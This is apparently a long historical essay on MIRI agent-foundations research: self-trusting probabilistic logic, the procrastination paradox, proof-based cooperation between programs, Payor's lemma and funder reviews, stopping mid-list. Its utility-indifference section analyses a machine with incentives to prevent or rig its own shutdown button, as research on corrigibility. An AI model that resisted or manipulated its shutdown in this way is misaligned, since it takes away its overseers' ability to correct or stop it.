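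Vladimir Slepnev noticed that an argument on the draft's fourth page did not work as written. The argument was that a sentence contradicted a stronger form of the principle, but that form covered only exact statements such as P(φ) = *p*, and the sentence was an inequality, that a probability was less than 1. Slepnev also asked whether closed intervals might allow the implication to hold in both directions. Yudkowsky replied that the group had tried them a fair bit without success. Christiano then posted an edited draft that addressed some of Slepnev's points.

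Other readers checked the fixed-point argument. A user, DavidS, warned that Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, whereas P has infinitely many coordinates, and recommended citing later versions by Ky Fan or Irving Glicksberg. Another user had already found a suitable version in a textbook. DavidS also doubted that the set in the first step was convex, and was told that mixtures of coherent functions are coherent, which is all the step requires. Fallenstein suggested a cleaner proof of the third step, and Christiano adopted it.

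Abram Demski, who has worked on logical uncertainty, worried that a one-way implication was too weak, and asked whether a function could satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every statement about its own probabilities. Christiano answered that no coherent function can be certain that the same number lies in two non-overlapping intervals. Demski accepted this, then asked whether a neater principle would work for the reverse direction. Christiano pointed out that it failed when the probability was exactly at an endpoint.

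These exchanges improved the draft but did not change its main result. They also show how easy the principle is to misstate. A reader of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the paper on the same forum, noticed that the guide stated the principle with ≤ on the left of the implication and < on the right. Under that version, given a tautology with probability 1, the function would have to assign probability 1 to the claim that 1 < P < 1. The same reader pointed out that the guide's liar sentence asserted its own truth.

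### Hopes for self-trust

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and said it seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote of a possible triumph over Tarski's theorem but warned that the Löbian obstacle remained. To overcome it, the group would need a version that a computer could run and a worked example of an agent using that version to modify itself. Yudkowsky also mentioned early work, which he said could easily fail, on a probabilistic set theory that would allow a set for every property, the assumption that led to Russell's paradox. MIRI announced a forthcoming paper on applying the result to set theory.

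Some readers took the result as evidence about MIRI itself. One said it made them considerably more confident that MIRI could produce original mathematics, and another had never expected anything scientifically noteworthy from the institute. The mathematician John Baez wrote about the draft on Google+ and then at greater length on a blog, which brought in readers from outside the forum. Christiano presented the work at Harvard on 15 October 2013, in the Logic at Harvard series, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

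Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who had written on decision theory, thought the result would bridge a fundamental gap if it held up. In the same comment, he described a decision problem where it did not help, a version of the five-and-ten problem with probabilities in place of proofs. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1", so that by the reasoning used for W its probability is exactly 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, and option B pays $5. A is worth $9 on average, yet there seemed to be a coherent function that satisfied the reflection principle and led an updateless agent to choose B. The function assigns probability 0 to the agent choosing A, and the principle puts no useful limit on what the function implies would happen in that case. Fallenstein had run into similar trouble and concluded that applying the theory to updateless agents would require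 new insights.

### What the function gets wrong about itself

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, constructed a sentence K equivalent to "P('K') < 1". If P(K) were less than 1, the probability function P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to K, which is a contradiction. So P(K) must be 1. But K is then false, so P assigns probability 1 to a false sentence about itself.

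Christiano replied that this was to be expected. The function can be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal amount, so it is unreliable about exact equalities. But the example also shows that the function cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle as a general statement. Each instance of the principle is true and has probability 1. The general statement, "for all φ, *a* and *b*, the principle holds", is also true, but Christiano noted that it has probability 0. If it held inside the language, "P('K') < 1" would imply that P('K') = 1.

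Researchers looking for a way around this later proved a stronger result. No coherent function that satisfies the reflection principle can give any positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. This rules out the approach they had hoped to use, which was to start from a small probability and raise it by repeated conditioning.

tickli found a related oddity. Let H be equivalent to "P('H') = 0". If P(H) were positive, the function would be certain that it was positive, so it would be certain that H was false. Hence P(H) = 0, and the function is certain that H is false, which means it is certain that P('H') > 0. By the reflection principle it is also certain that P('H') is less than 1/10, less than 1/100, and so on for every such fraction. No ordinary number is positive and smaller than all of them. The function must therefore put all its weight on nonstandard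 models, structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but also contain "numbers" larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves this as a general result, credits it to Fallenstein, and notes that the latest draft of the paper includes it.

An agent should care about even an infinitesimal error in a probability if its probabilities come only from models that contain extra numbers beyond the ordinary 1, 2, 3 and so on. In such a model, an event can happen "eventually" without happening at any ordinary step.

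### The button nobody presses

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, written up at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, depends on an event of that kind. There is one agent for each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. They all want some agent to press a button at some time, and do not care when. Agent *n* reasons in a theory Tₙ, and each theory proves that the next is sound, as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence. Qₙ is the sentence "some agent after agent *n* presses the button". Agent *n* presses the button unless Tₙ proves Qₙ.

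1. Tₙ can describe the next agent's rule. So it proves that agent *n*+1 either presses or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ of Qₙ₊₁.
2. If agent *n*+1 presses, Qₙ is true.
3. If agent *n*+1 has a proof of Qₙ₊₁, then Qₙ₊₁ is true, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Somebody presses after agent *n*+1, so Qₙ is true in this case too.
4. Tₙ therefore proves Qₙ, and agent *n* leaves the button alone.

The argument applies to every agent, so nobody ever presses, and every Qₙ is false. All the theories in the sequence therefore prove falsehoods, but they can still be consistent. Each theory proves that some later agent presses, and also proves, for any particular later agent, that it does not. A finite proof cannot go through infinitely many agents one by one to reach a contradiction.

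Each agent in the sequence could approve its successor, so the sequence met the formal requirement for self-trust. The paradox shows that this requirement was too weak, a case of misformalization. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result that their theories are consistent still holds, but a safe agent would need theories that are also sound.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a partial repair that came out of work with Christiano at the same workshop. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each theory is

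Tₙ = PA + "if *n* does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove for any particular *n*, by decoding the number, that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. So Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove in a single statement that no *n* encodes such a proof, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent.

Fallenstein then had to show that the theories are consistent. Suppose, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. Then the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, so Tₙ is just PA. Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the consistency of PA, and each earlier theory, back to T₀, adds another layer of consistency. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. It therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Now suppose T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC could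 verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because otherwise an earlier one would prove a contradiction. Every extra axiom is therefore true, so all the theories are sound.

These theories can support an infinite sequence of agents, but only for goals that a single counterexample would refute, such as Fallenstein's "do not destroy the world" or the goal that the dam never overflows. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that the dam never overflows and it overflowed on day 500, a long enough calculation in PA would prove the overflow, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. An agent that trusts Tₙ₊₁ to be consistent can therefore trust this proof. But no finite amount of waiting refutes the claim that somebody will press the button, so trusting the next theory's consistency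 gives an agent no reason to believe what that theory proves about the button.

### Procrastination with probabilities

An agent using Christiano's function does not need a proof that its successor is sound, but Fallenstein showed in a 2014 note that it can still procrastinate. The following derivation uses only coherence and the reflection principle. Suppose that each agent *n* presses the button exactly when P(Qₙ) < 0.9, where Qₙ is the statement that some later agent will press it.

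Suppose that P(Qₙ) is below 0.9 for some *n*. Then P(Qₙ₊₁) is also below 0.9, because anyone who presses after agent *n*+1 also presses after agent *n*. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('Qₙ₊₁') < 0.9, and therefore to agent *n*+1 pressing. Since Qₙ is true if agent *n*+1 presses, P(Qₙ) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. So P(Qₙ) is at least 0.9 for every *n*, and no agent presses.

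Each agent is at least 90 percent sure that somebody will press the button, but nobody ever does. The small errors that the reflection principle permits grow into a completely wrong forecast. Reflective oracles, which were developed from Christiano's logic, can fail in the same way. An oracle can report that somebody will certainly press the button when none of the agents does.

The 2013 theorem still holds despite the paradox, since a coherent function that satisfies the reflection principle exists. But the paradox shows that an agent cannot trust such a function, and successors using it, to achieve every goal the agent can express. Yudkowsky had asked for a worked example of a self-modifying agent before anyone declared the obstacle overcome, and in this example the approach failed. MIRI claimed more than the theorem proved when it described the result as a definition of truth fit for reflective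 reasoning.

Some readers found the problem artificial because it disappears with a deadline: the last agent cannot pass the job on, so it presses the button. The problem also disappears if the value of pressing later falls to almost nothing in the distant future. Defenders answered that a person sees at once that somebody has to act, even in the infinite case, and that a theory of trust that doesn't account for this is incomplete. The paradox gives no reason to expect a real machine with a deadline to stall, but it does show that the formal conditions for trust were insufficient.

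In 2013, Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents would tile. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a form of reflection in the proof assistant HOL4, and logical induction provided a computable way to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. In 2025, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport) sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

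### Rough notes from the December workshop

Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear, even as drafts. In December 2013, participants tried writing up their new results during the workshop and in the days just after it. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* lists seven short notes, two of which drew corrections or challenges in the comments.

One commenter pointed out that the note on the procrastination paradox assumed, without saying so, that arithmetic can define the list of theories. Otherwise "agent *n* presses unless Tₙ proves Qₙ" is not a sentence of arithmetic. A participant agreed. The assumption is undemanding, because a machine must be able to work out which theory its successor uses. The commenter also argued that a computable sequence of this kind could never be useful, because one can always collapse it into a single computable theory. The participant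 answered that T₀ already is that theory, since it proves everything the later ones do, but that an agent using T₀ can approve a successor using T₁ and not one using T₀. T₁ is therefore useful even though it is weaker. The commenter doubted that T₀ had to contain the later theories, and the participant replied that it does whenever the theories are computable.

The other challenge concerned Demski's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The method picks sentences at random and keeps each one consistent with those already chosen. Suppose exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property. If nothing else is known about a particular number in that range, one would expect it to have the property with probability 0.9. According to the workshop note, Demski's method gives a probability near 0.5.

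A commenter replied that the note had conditioned on the evidence incorrectly. If three sentences *a*, *b* and *c* are each true or false with equal probability, and the evidence is that exactly one is true, each should have probability 1/3. Settling *a* by a coin toss before applying the evidence wrongly gives it 1/2. The note's author conceded that it might contain an error, having been written in a rush, but offered a better example. In this example, *q* is the sentence "exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c* is true", and the method settles *a* first, then *q*, then *b* and *c*. Correct conditioning on *q* then gives probability 1/2 to *a* and 1/4 each to *b* and *c*, because *a* is true in half of the cases in which *q* is true, and the other half are divided between *b* and *c*. The method therefore does favour some sentences over others, despite the weakness in the original argument. *Results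 from MIRI's December workshop* has a further reply from a reader who found the new example clarifying but was still unsure how much the problem mattered, since simpler theories might outweigh the awkward ones.

### Responses from logicians and philosophers

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, addressed the tiling problem in the 2013 paper "Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness". Weaver adds to Peano arithmetic an assertibility predicate, which applies to sentences one is entitled to assert. The paper's main result is that any such system that is sound for arithmetic effectively verifies its own soundness. Löb's theorem still prevents the system from proving outright that all its theorems are true, so the verification has to use the new predicate.

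In logics of assertibility, one can refute the liar sentence "this sentence is not assertible" but cannot prove that it is not assertible. One can prove only that if it were, a contradiction would be assertible too. Whether verification based on assertibility amounts to self-trust depends on how far assertible sentences can depart from true ones. If each agent in an endless line could leave a button unpressed because it was entitled to assert that a later agent would press it, the button would never be pressed and every one of those assertions would be false.

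Philosophers studied self-referential sentences for their own reasons. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that such cases can give a rational agent reason to violate the laws of probability, and Catrin Campbell-Moore published a reply in 2015. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) connects the subject with a paradox named after David Kaplan and Richard Montague. The paradox arises from factivity, the principle that if □φ then φ, and necessitation, the rule that one may conclude □φ after proving φ. Let K be equivalent to "not □K". By factivity, □K would imply K, and hence not □K, so □K is false. This proves K, and necessitation then gives □K, which is a contradiction. Theories of truth that allow self-reference divide roughly into those without factivity and those without necessitation.

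The dam program's difficulty is related. The program needs factivity to trust its own theory, but PA cannot prove factivity for every sentence because provability in PA obeys necessitation. If □ means "has probability 1", K becomes Armstrong's sentence. Christiano's function assigns probability 1 to K but probability 0 to the sentence "P('K') = 1", so necessitation fails and the contradiction does not arise.

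*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead gives up exact probabilities for some sentences. It adapts a method that Saul Kripke devised for truth, and gives these sentences only a range of values. For a paradoxical sentence, the range may be the whole interval from 0 to 1. Christiano's function gives every sentence an exact probability, but with small errors about those probabilities. The Kripkean theory avoids the errors but leaves some sentences without an exact probability. The 2013 draft had identified a similar drawback in Kripke-style theories of truth, which leave undefined many sentences that an agent might care about.

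### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed a method called utility indifference in 2010 for a different control problem. Suppose a machine should pursue its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, then switch to the goal of shutting down safely. If the machine expects to do better under one goal than the other, it has a reason to prevent the press or to bring it about. Armstrong proposed adding a compensating amount to the machine's utility so that it would gain nothing by doing either.

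For a given action, let *p* be the probability that someone presses the button. Let N be the expected normal utility if nobody does, and S the expected shutdown utility if somebody does. After a press, the machine receives its shutdown utility plus N − S. The expected value of the action is then

(1 − *p*)N + *p*(S + N − S) = N.

The probability *p* has dropped out, so the machine has no interest in making a press more or less likely for its own sake.

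N can still depend on *when* people press. Suppose a trading program makes $100 in a good market and nothing in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If presses are unrelated to the market, N is $50. Now suppose the program can rig the button to be pressed in a bad market and not in a good one. N counts only the cases without a press, so it rises to $100, and the program would pay up to $50 to rig its own shutdown button. In general, a correction that averages over the cases without a press removes the machine's incentive to change how often presses happen, but gives it an incentive to change the circumstances in which they happen.

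This incentive disappears if N is calculated as if something held the button unpressed whatever the market did, because N is then $50 with or without the rigging. But the machine still evaluates every plan as if the button won't be pressed, so it would give up its shutdown equipment to save a cent and would have no reason to build the button into its successors.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that he and Fallenstein had noticed that the original proposal completely failed to work. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong were less harsh in their 2015 paper "Corrigibility", which examines utility functions meant to make an agent shut down on request, give it no incentive to cause or prevent the request, and make it pass this behaviour on to whatever it builds. They found some of the proposals interesting, but none had been shown to meet all these requirements, and they called the problem wide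 open. Both verdicts fit the calculation above. The compensation makes *p* cancel, as intended, but this defines indifference too narrowly for a machine that can influence when people press the button or that builds other machines.

Armstrong co-wrote the paper and kept working on the method. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke distinguished several aims that such methods can have. One aim, which they called effective disbelief, is to make an agent behave as if a particular event could never happen. A machine with a shutdown button should not plan that way, but designers want this behavior for some other uses.

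## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code, 2013 to 2023

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving that an equally strong successor reasons soundly. At MIRI's April 2013 workshop, researchers used the same theorem to get two programs to cooperate. The programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each reads the other's source code before it moves. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

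Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept of program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither programmer could score more by submitting a different program against the other's. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Any other program gets at most 1 point against CliqueBot, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. But two CliqueBots that differ only in the name of a variable will defect against each other. A program that simulates its opponent avoids this problem, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

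### FairBot and PrudentBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proof instead of simulation to predict an opponent's move. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if there is one and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

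Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself. The argument also works for two FairBots written by different people, so each cooperates with the other.

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A. Both follow from the programs' code.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
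4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Both proofs therefore exist, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues label line 3 a tautology, but strictly it is a true fact about provability. No similar argument proves defection, because FairBot defects only when no proof exists, and PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a PA proof, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

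FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by adding a test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the added test. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses the stronger system. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot will defect against it. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but the stronger system can. Once FairBot has passed, each program will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues showed that some test involving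 a third program is unavoidable, because in the family of agents they studied, any agent that bases its choice only on how its opponent treats it will cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot.

They did not claim that PrudentBot was the best possible player. Any program loses to some other program built to punish it, and they described a family of slow-moving FairBots with which PrudentBot eventually fails to cooperate. They only hinted at the proof of that last claim because the full version had grown too long. They also did not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They said they had shown that a better decision theory was possible, not that it was practical.

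### From endless searches to finite ones

No computer can run FairBot as defined, because it would have to check infinitely many proofs before defecting. Barasz and colleagues called their move from programs to logic a "bait-and-switch". They justified it by saying that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. They also said, but did not prove, that with the right parameters "all of our theorems will hold" for programs with finite searches. The LessWrong announcement, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise based the result on a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

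Forum writers had been thinking about finite proof searches for some time. *AI cooperation in practice* asked what a program would return if it checked every proof up to some huge length and returned 1 if it found a proof that it returns 1. When one poster sketched a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a reader objected that the length of a proof need not grow in proportion to the length of the program it is about, because proofs in some theories are written very inefficiently. The poster agreed that the sketch needed an explicit assumption about proof length.

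Andrew Critch, a mathematician at MIRI, recalled in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people expected the bounded agents to cooperate, but none had produced a satisfactory proof. Critch suspected the claim might be hard to write up because it was false, but then published a proof that it was true for FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

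Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, restated the theorem in a convenient form. Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about a number *k*, and let □ₘ mean "has a proof of at most *m* characters". Suppose that for some number *k*₁ the proof system establishes

for all *k* > *k*₁, □_f(k) *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*].

Then there is a number *k*₂ such that the system also proves

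for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*[*k*].

The function *f* must be computable and increasing, and must grow faster than log *k*. The system must be able to express every computable function, write the number *k* in roughly log *k* characters, and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. It must also be able to verify any proof of *n* characters with another proof of at most *e*·*n* characters, where *e* is a constant.

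The proof follows the usual one for Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths:

1. Choose a limit *g*(*k*) well below *f*(*k*). Construct a sentence Ψ[*k*] equivalent to "if Ψ[*k*] has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*[*k*]".
2. Suppose Ψ[*k*] has such a proof. A second proof, of at most *e*·*g*(*k*) characters, verifies the first. Together they give a proof of *p*[*k*] whose length is about (1 + *e*)·*g*(*k*), plus some multiple of log *k* for writing *k* down.
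3. If that total is at most *f*(*k*), the hypothesis yields *p*[*k*]. The system has now proved Ψ[*k*] for all large *k* at once.
4. Putting a particular *k* into this general proof adds only a multiple of log *k* characters. For large *k* the result is shorter than *g*(*k*), so Ψ[*k*] has the short proof it mentions, and *p*[*k*] follows.

The condition on *f* is meant to leave enough room in steps 2 and 4. As printed in 2022, it requires only that *f*(*k*) exceed some positive multiple of log *k*, which is too weak. If a proof must end with its conclusion written out in full, one can pick a multiple so small that no proof of *p*[*k*] fits into *f*(*k*) characters. The hypothesis is then vacuously true even if *p*[*k*] is false, and the theorem would "prove" the falsehood. Requiring *f*(*k*) to outgrow every multiple of log *k* fixes this. The error does not affect the paper's applications,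 in which *f*(*k*) is *k* or about half of *k*.

For a FairBot that searches proofs of up to *k* characters, let *p*[*k*] be "this FairBot cooperates with its copy" and let *f*(*k*) = *k*. FairBot's code guarantees that the theorem's hypothesis holds, so the two copies cooperate whenever *k* is large enough, though the theorem does not give a threshold. Critch also proved that such agents cooperate with a wide class of others, roughly those that always cooperate with anyone whose cooperation is easy to verify.

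### The preprint and the journal article

Critch posted five versions of the preprint in 2016, on 12 February, 19 February, 31 March, 4 April and 24 August. The Journal of Symbolic Logic published the article online in April 2019.

That July, in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) publicly objected to the fourth version. Stevens accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it applied to real programs. An agent reasoning in PA cannot tell whether its "numbers" include nonstandard ones, which are larger than every ordinary number. Stevens argued that the threshold might be one of these, in which case no real search would be long enough. Stevens credited the worry to Miëtek Bak, whom John Aspden had pressed to explain it clearly.

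The objection fails against the theorem as Stevens wrote it. The threshold is outside the "PA proves" sign, so it is an ordinary number. A FairBot also searches through finite strings on a computer, including any proof of ordinary length, rather than reasoning inside a model of arithmetic. A practical version of the objection remains, because an ordinary number can still be far too large for any computer.

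The fifth version came a month after Stevens's note, and its file was about twice the size of the fourth. The submission history doesn't include a reason for the revision, so we can't tell from the timing whether the note prompted it. Stevens's description of the theorem in the fourth version differs from Critch and colleagues' 2022 description of the journal theorem, although Stevens may have simplified some details.

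| | Fourth preprint version, according to Stevens | Journal theorem, according to Critch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system | Peano arithmetic | Any system that meets the listed conditions |
| Length of a proof | Number of lines | Number of characters |
| Hypothesis | Holds for every *k* | Holds for every *k* above some *k*₁ |
| Cost of verifying a proof | Not stated | Any increasing computable function of its length |

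The claims in the abstract became more modest. In the 2016 preprint, Critch wrote of "powerful implications" for game theory and described cooperation based on Löb's theorem as much more robust than cooperation based on identical code. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019) dropped both phrases. In the new abstract, Critch wrote that the agents sometimes achieve mutual cooperation and are never exploited. The new abstract does not mention any mistake in the preprint.

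### Wrong guesses and open cases

Critch, Dennis and Russell call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total, audiences spent about five minutes discussing in small groups what two copies would do. By an informal count, about 95 percent guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. They usually thought the program would have to prove that it proves that it proves, and so on, until it ran out of space. The self-referential sentence Ψ removes the need for that regress.

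The mirror-image program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof is that short. By the same theorem, two copies of CUPOD with a large limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks like the nicer of the two programs because it never exploits anyone.

The theorem also contradicts one of the paper's own answers. A program called DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues set its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, and a footnote gives the answer as mutual cooperation. For a large limit *k*, that answer is false:

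1. Suppose some proof of at most *k*/2 characters shows that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.
2. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects", which is then vacuously true.
3. DIMCID's search then succeeds, so DIMCID defects.
4. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it does defect for every large *k*.

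CooperateBot cooperates anyway, so DIMCID exploits it. DIMCID defects because of the same kind of spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem. Critch and colleagues use this reasoning correctly a page later to show that two DIMCIDs defect against each other, and none of their numbered theorems depends on the footnote. Critch's 2016 blog post had already reported a similar result, that a program called IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot.

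Other pairings remained open in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Symmetry does not settle the conjecture, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. Proving it would require showing that one program's search fails and that the other program cannot prove this failure.

They also asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, and said it was unclear whether known results covered all the agents in the 2014 paper. The earlier assurance that every theorem would carry over was therefore an overclaim. Nobody had refuted it, but eight years later PrudentBot, one of that paper's two main agents, still lacked the promised finite version. PrudentBot needs a proof that its opponent's search fails, whereas the bounded Löb theorem yields proofs that searches succeed.

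Speed is a further limit, because a program that checks strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem works for any search order, so programmers could put the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. That is true, but programmers can do this only if they know roughly what the opponent looks like. Entrants in one tournament of code-reading programs used a much weaker test, as interviewer Daniel Filan recalled in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Many of their programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained an agreed string of text, so a defector could pass the test by including the string.

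Critch and colleagues suggested that two institutions could cooperate in the same way, by inspecting each other's rules and signing a self-fulfilling prediction that both will cooperate. Critch later narrowed this claim in *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, writing that when real people meet the hypotheses of Löb's theorem, its conclusion is only sometimes true.

### Payor's lemma

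Critch spent part of 2022 and 2023 looking for simpler proofs. One of the resulting posts, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses a lemma by James Payor:

If PA ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA ⊢ *x*.

1. PA ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*), a tautology.
2. PA ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from line 1 by the basic rules for □.
3. PA ⊢ □*x* → *x*, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*), because PA has proved line 3.
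5. PA ⊢ *x*, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof needs neither the sentence Ψ nor the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. Critch first assumed a two-way implication, then noticed that one direction was enough.

To apply the lemma, let E be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E, so □(□E → E) → E holds, and E follows by the lemma. Critch called this approach roughly three times as efficient, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs. But an agent's running time also depends on the order in which it searches, so agents using the simpler proofs would not necessarily agree three times faster. Line 3 also shows that anything satisfying Payor's assumption satisfies Löb's, so in PA the lemma gives easier proofs of conclusions that already follow from Löb's theorem.

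A reader's question about *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* revealed a missing condition. Critch had allowed the agents to use different proof systems and treated whatever they could all prove as the output of one combined system. In the comments, Critch conceded that this interpretation requires finite extensions of PA and that the post should have said so. The theorem holds without the condition because the combined □ still obeys the necessary rules.

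Two other objections in the same thread were mistaken. One commenter suspected that the argument would also prove "not E", which would make the system inconsistent, but withdrew the objection after realizing that the agents act on proofs of cooperation, not proofs of defection. Another comment suggested that an agent would cooperate if it could prove that no argument for cooperation existed. This was withdrawn in an edit because, by Löb's theorem, the agent could never prove that.

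A reader of *Löb's Lemma*, a post that isolates the part of Löb's proof that does not use its hypothesis, questioned a combination of two rules. The deduction theorem lets one assume φ, derive ψ and conclude φ → ψ. Necessitation lets one go from a proved φ to □φ. Applying necessitation to an assumed φ would therefore give φ → □φ for every sentence φ. If φ is "PA is consistent", PA would then prove that if it is consistent, it proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out for a consistent PA, so PA would prove itself inconsistent. A respondent agreed that the rules cannot be combined freely, but clarified the proof without overturning it by explaining that both are valid for PA when necessitation applies only to what PA proves without extra assumptions.

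Payor corrected a broader claim in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. In the simplest construction, Alice cooperates exactly when she can prove "if I cooperate, Bob cooperates", and Bob cooperates if he can prove that Alice does. Alice cooperates only when her cooperation is provable, so if she cooperates, Bob can prove it and cooperates too. Alice can prove this, so she cooperates. Payor acknowledged a flaw in the post, that Bob must know that Alice never cooperates for reasons he cannot verify. Payor later added a note that the constructions might be closer to using Löb's theorem than the title implied, and that if they did work better, the reason was unclear.

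*Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Critch's strategy works for a known game in which somebody has already defined "cooperation", but does not tell an agent how to decide in general, a limit that no shorter proof removes.

The main hope for Payor's lemma was that it might still hold when probabilities replace proofs, a setting in which Löb's theorem fails. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claimed such a result in its title, but in a later note its author stands by only "some of the core intuitions". LessWrong's reference page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version as a possibility.

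## A funder commissions reviews of MIRI papers, 2016

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy chose both the reviewers of MIRI's research and the questions they would answer. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found the research especially hard to evaluate, because it often fits no academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Most of the people who found mistakes in the work on program cooperation, by contrast, were volunteers who chose what to read.

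### Reviewers, questions and papers

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) counted twelve anonymous reviewers, eight external and four internal. The internal reviewers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student, although Open Philanthropy's figures for each paper account for only seven of the eight.

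The external reviewers assessed a paper's soundness and novelty, how long someone else would need to get similar results, and what it added to the understanding of good reasoning under deductive limitations, meaning a limited ability to work out logical consequences. The internal reviewers judged whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it looked next to other approaches. Neither group had to check the proofs line by line. On the forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the question closest to a proof check was whether a paper addressed its main questions "in a logically defensible way", and one external reviewer left it blank.

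MIRI submitted work from the previous 18 months, favouring newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The reviewers considered five results:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Kumar, on a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic
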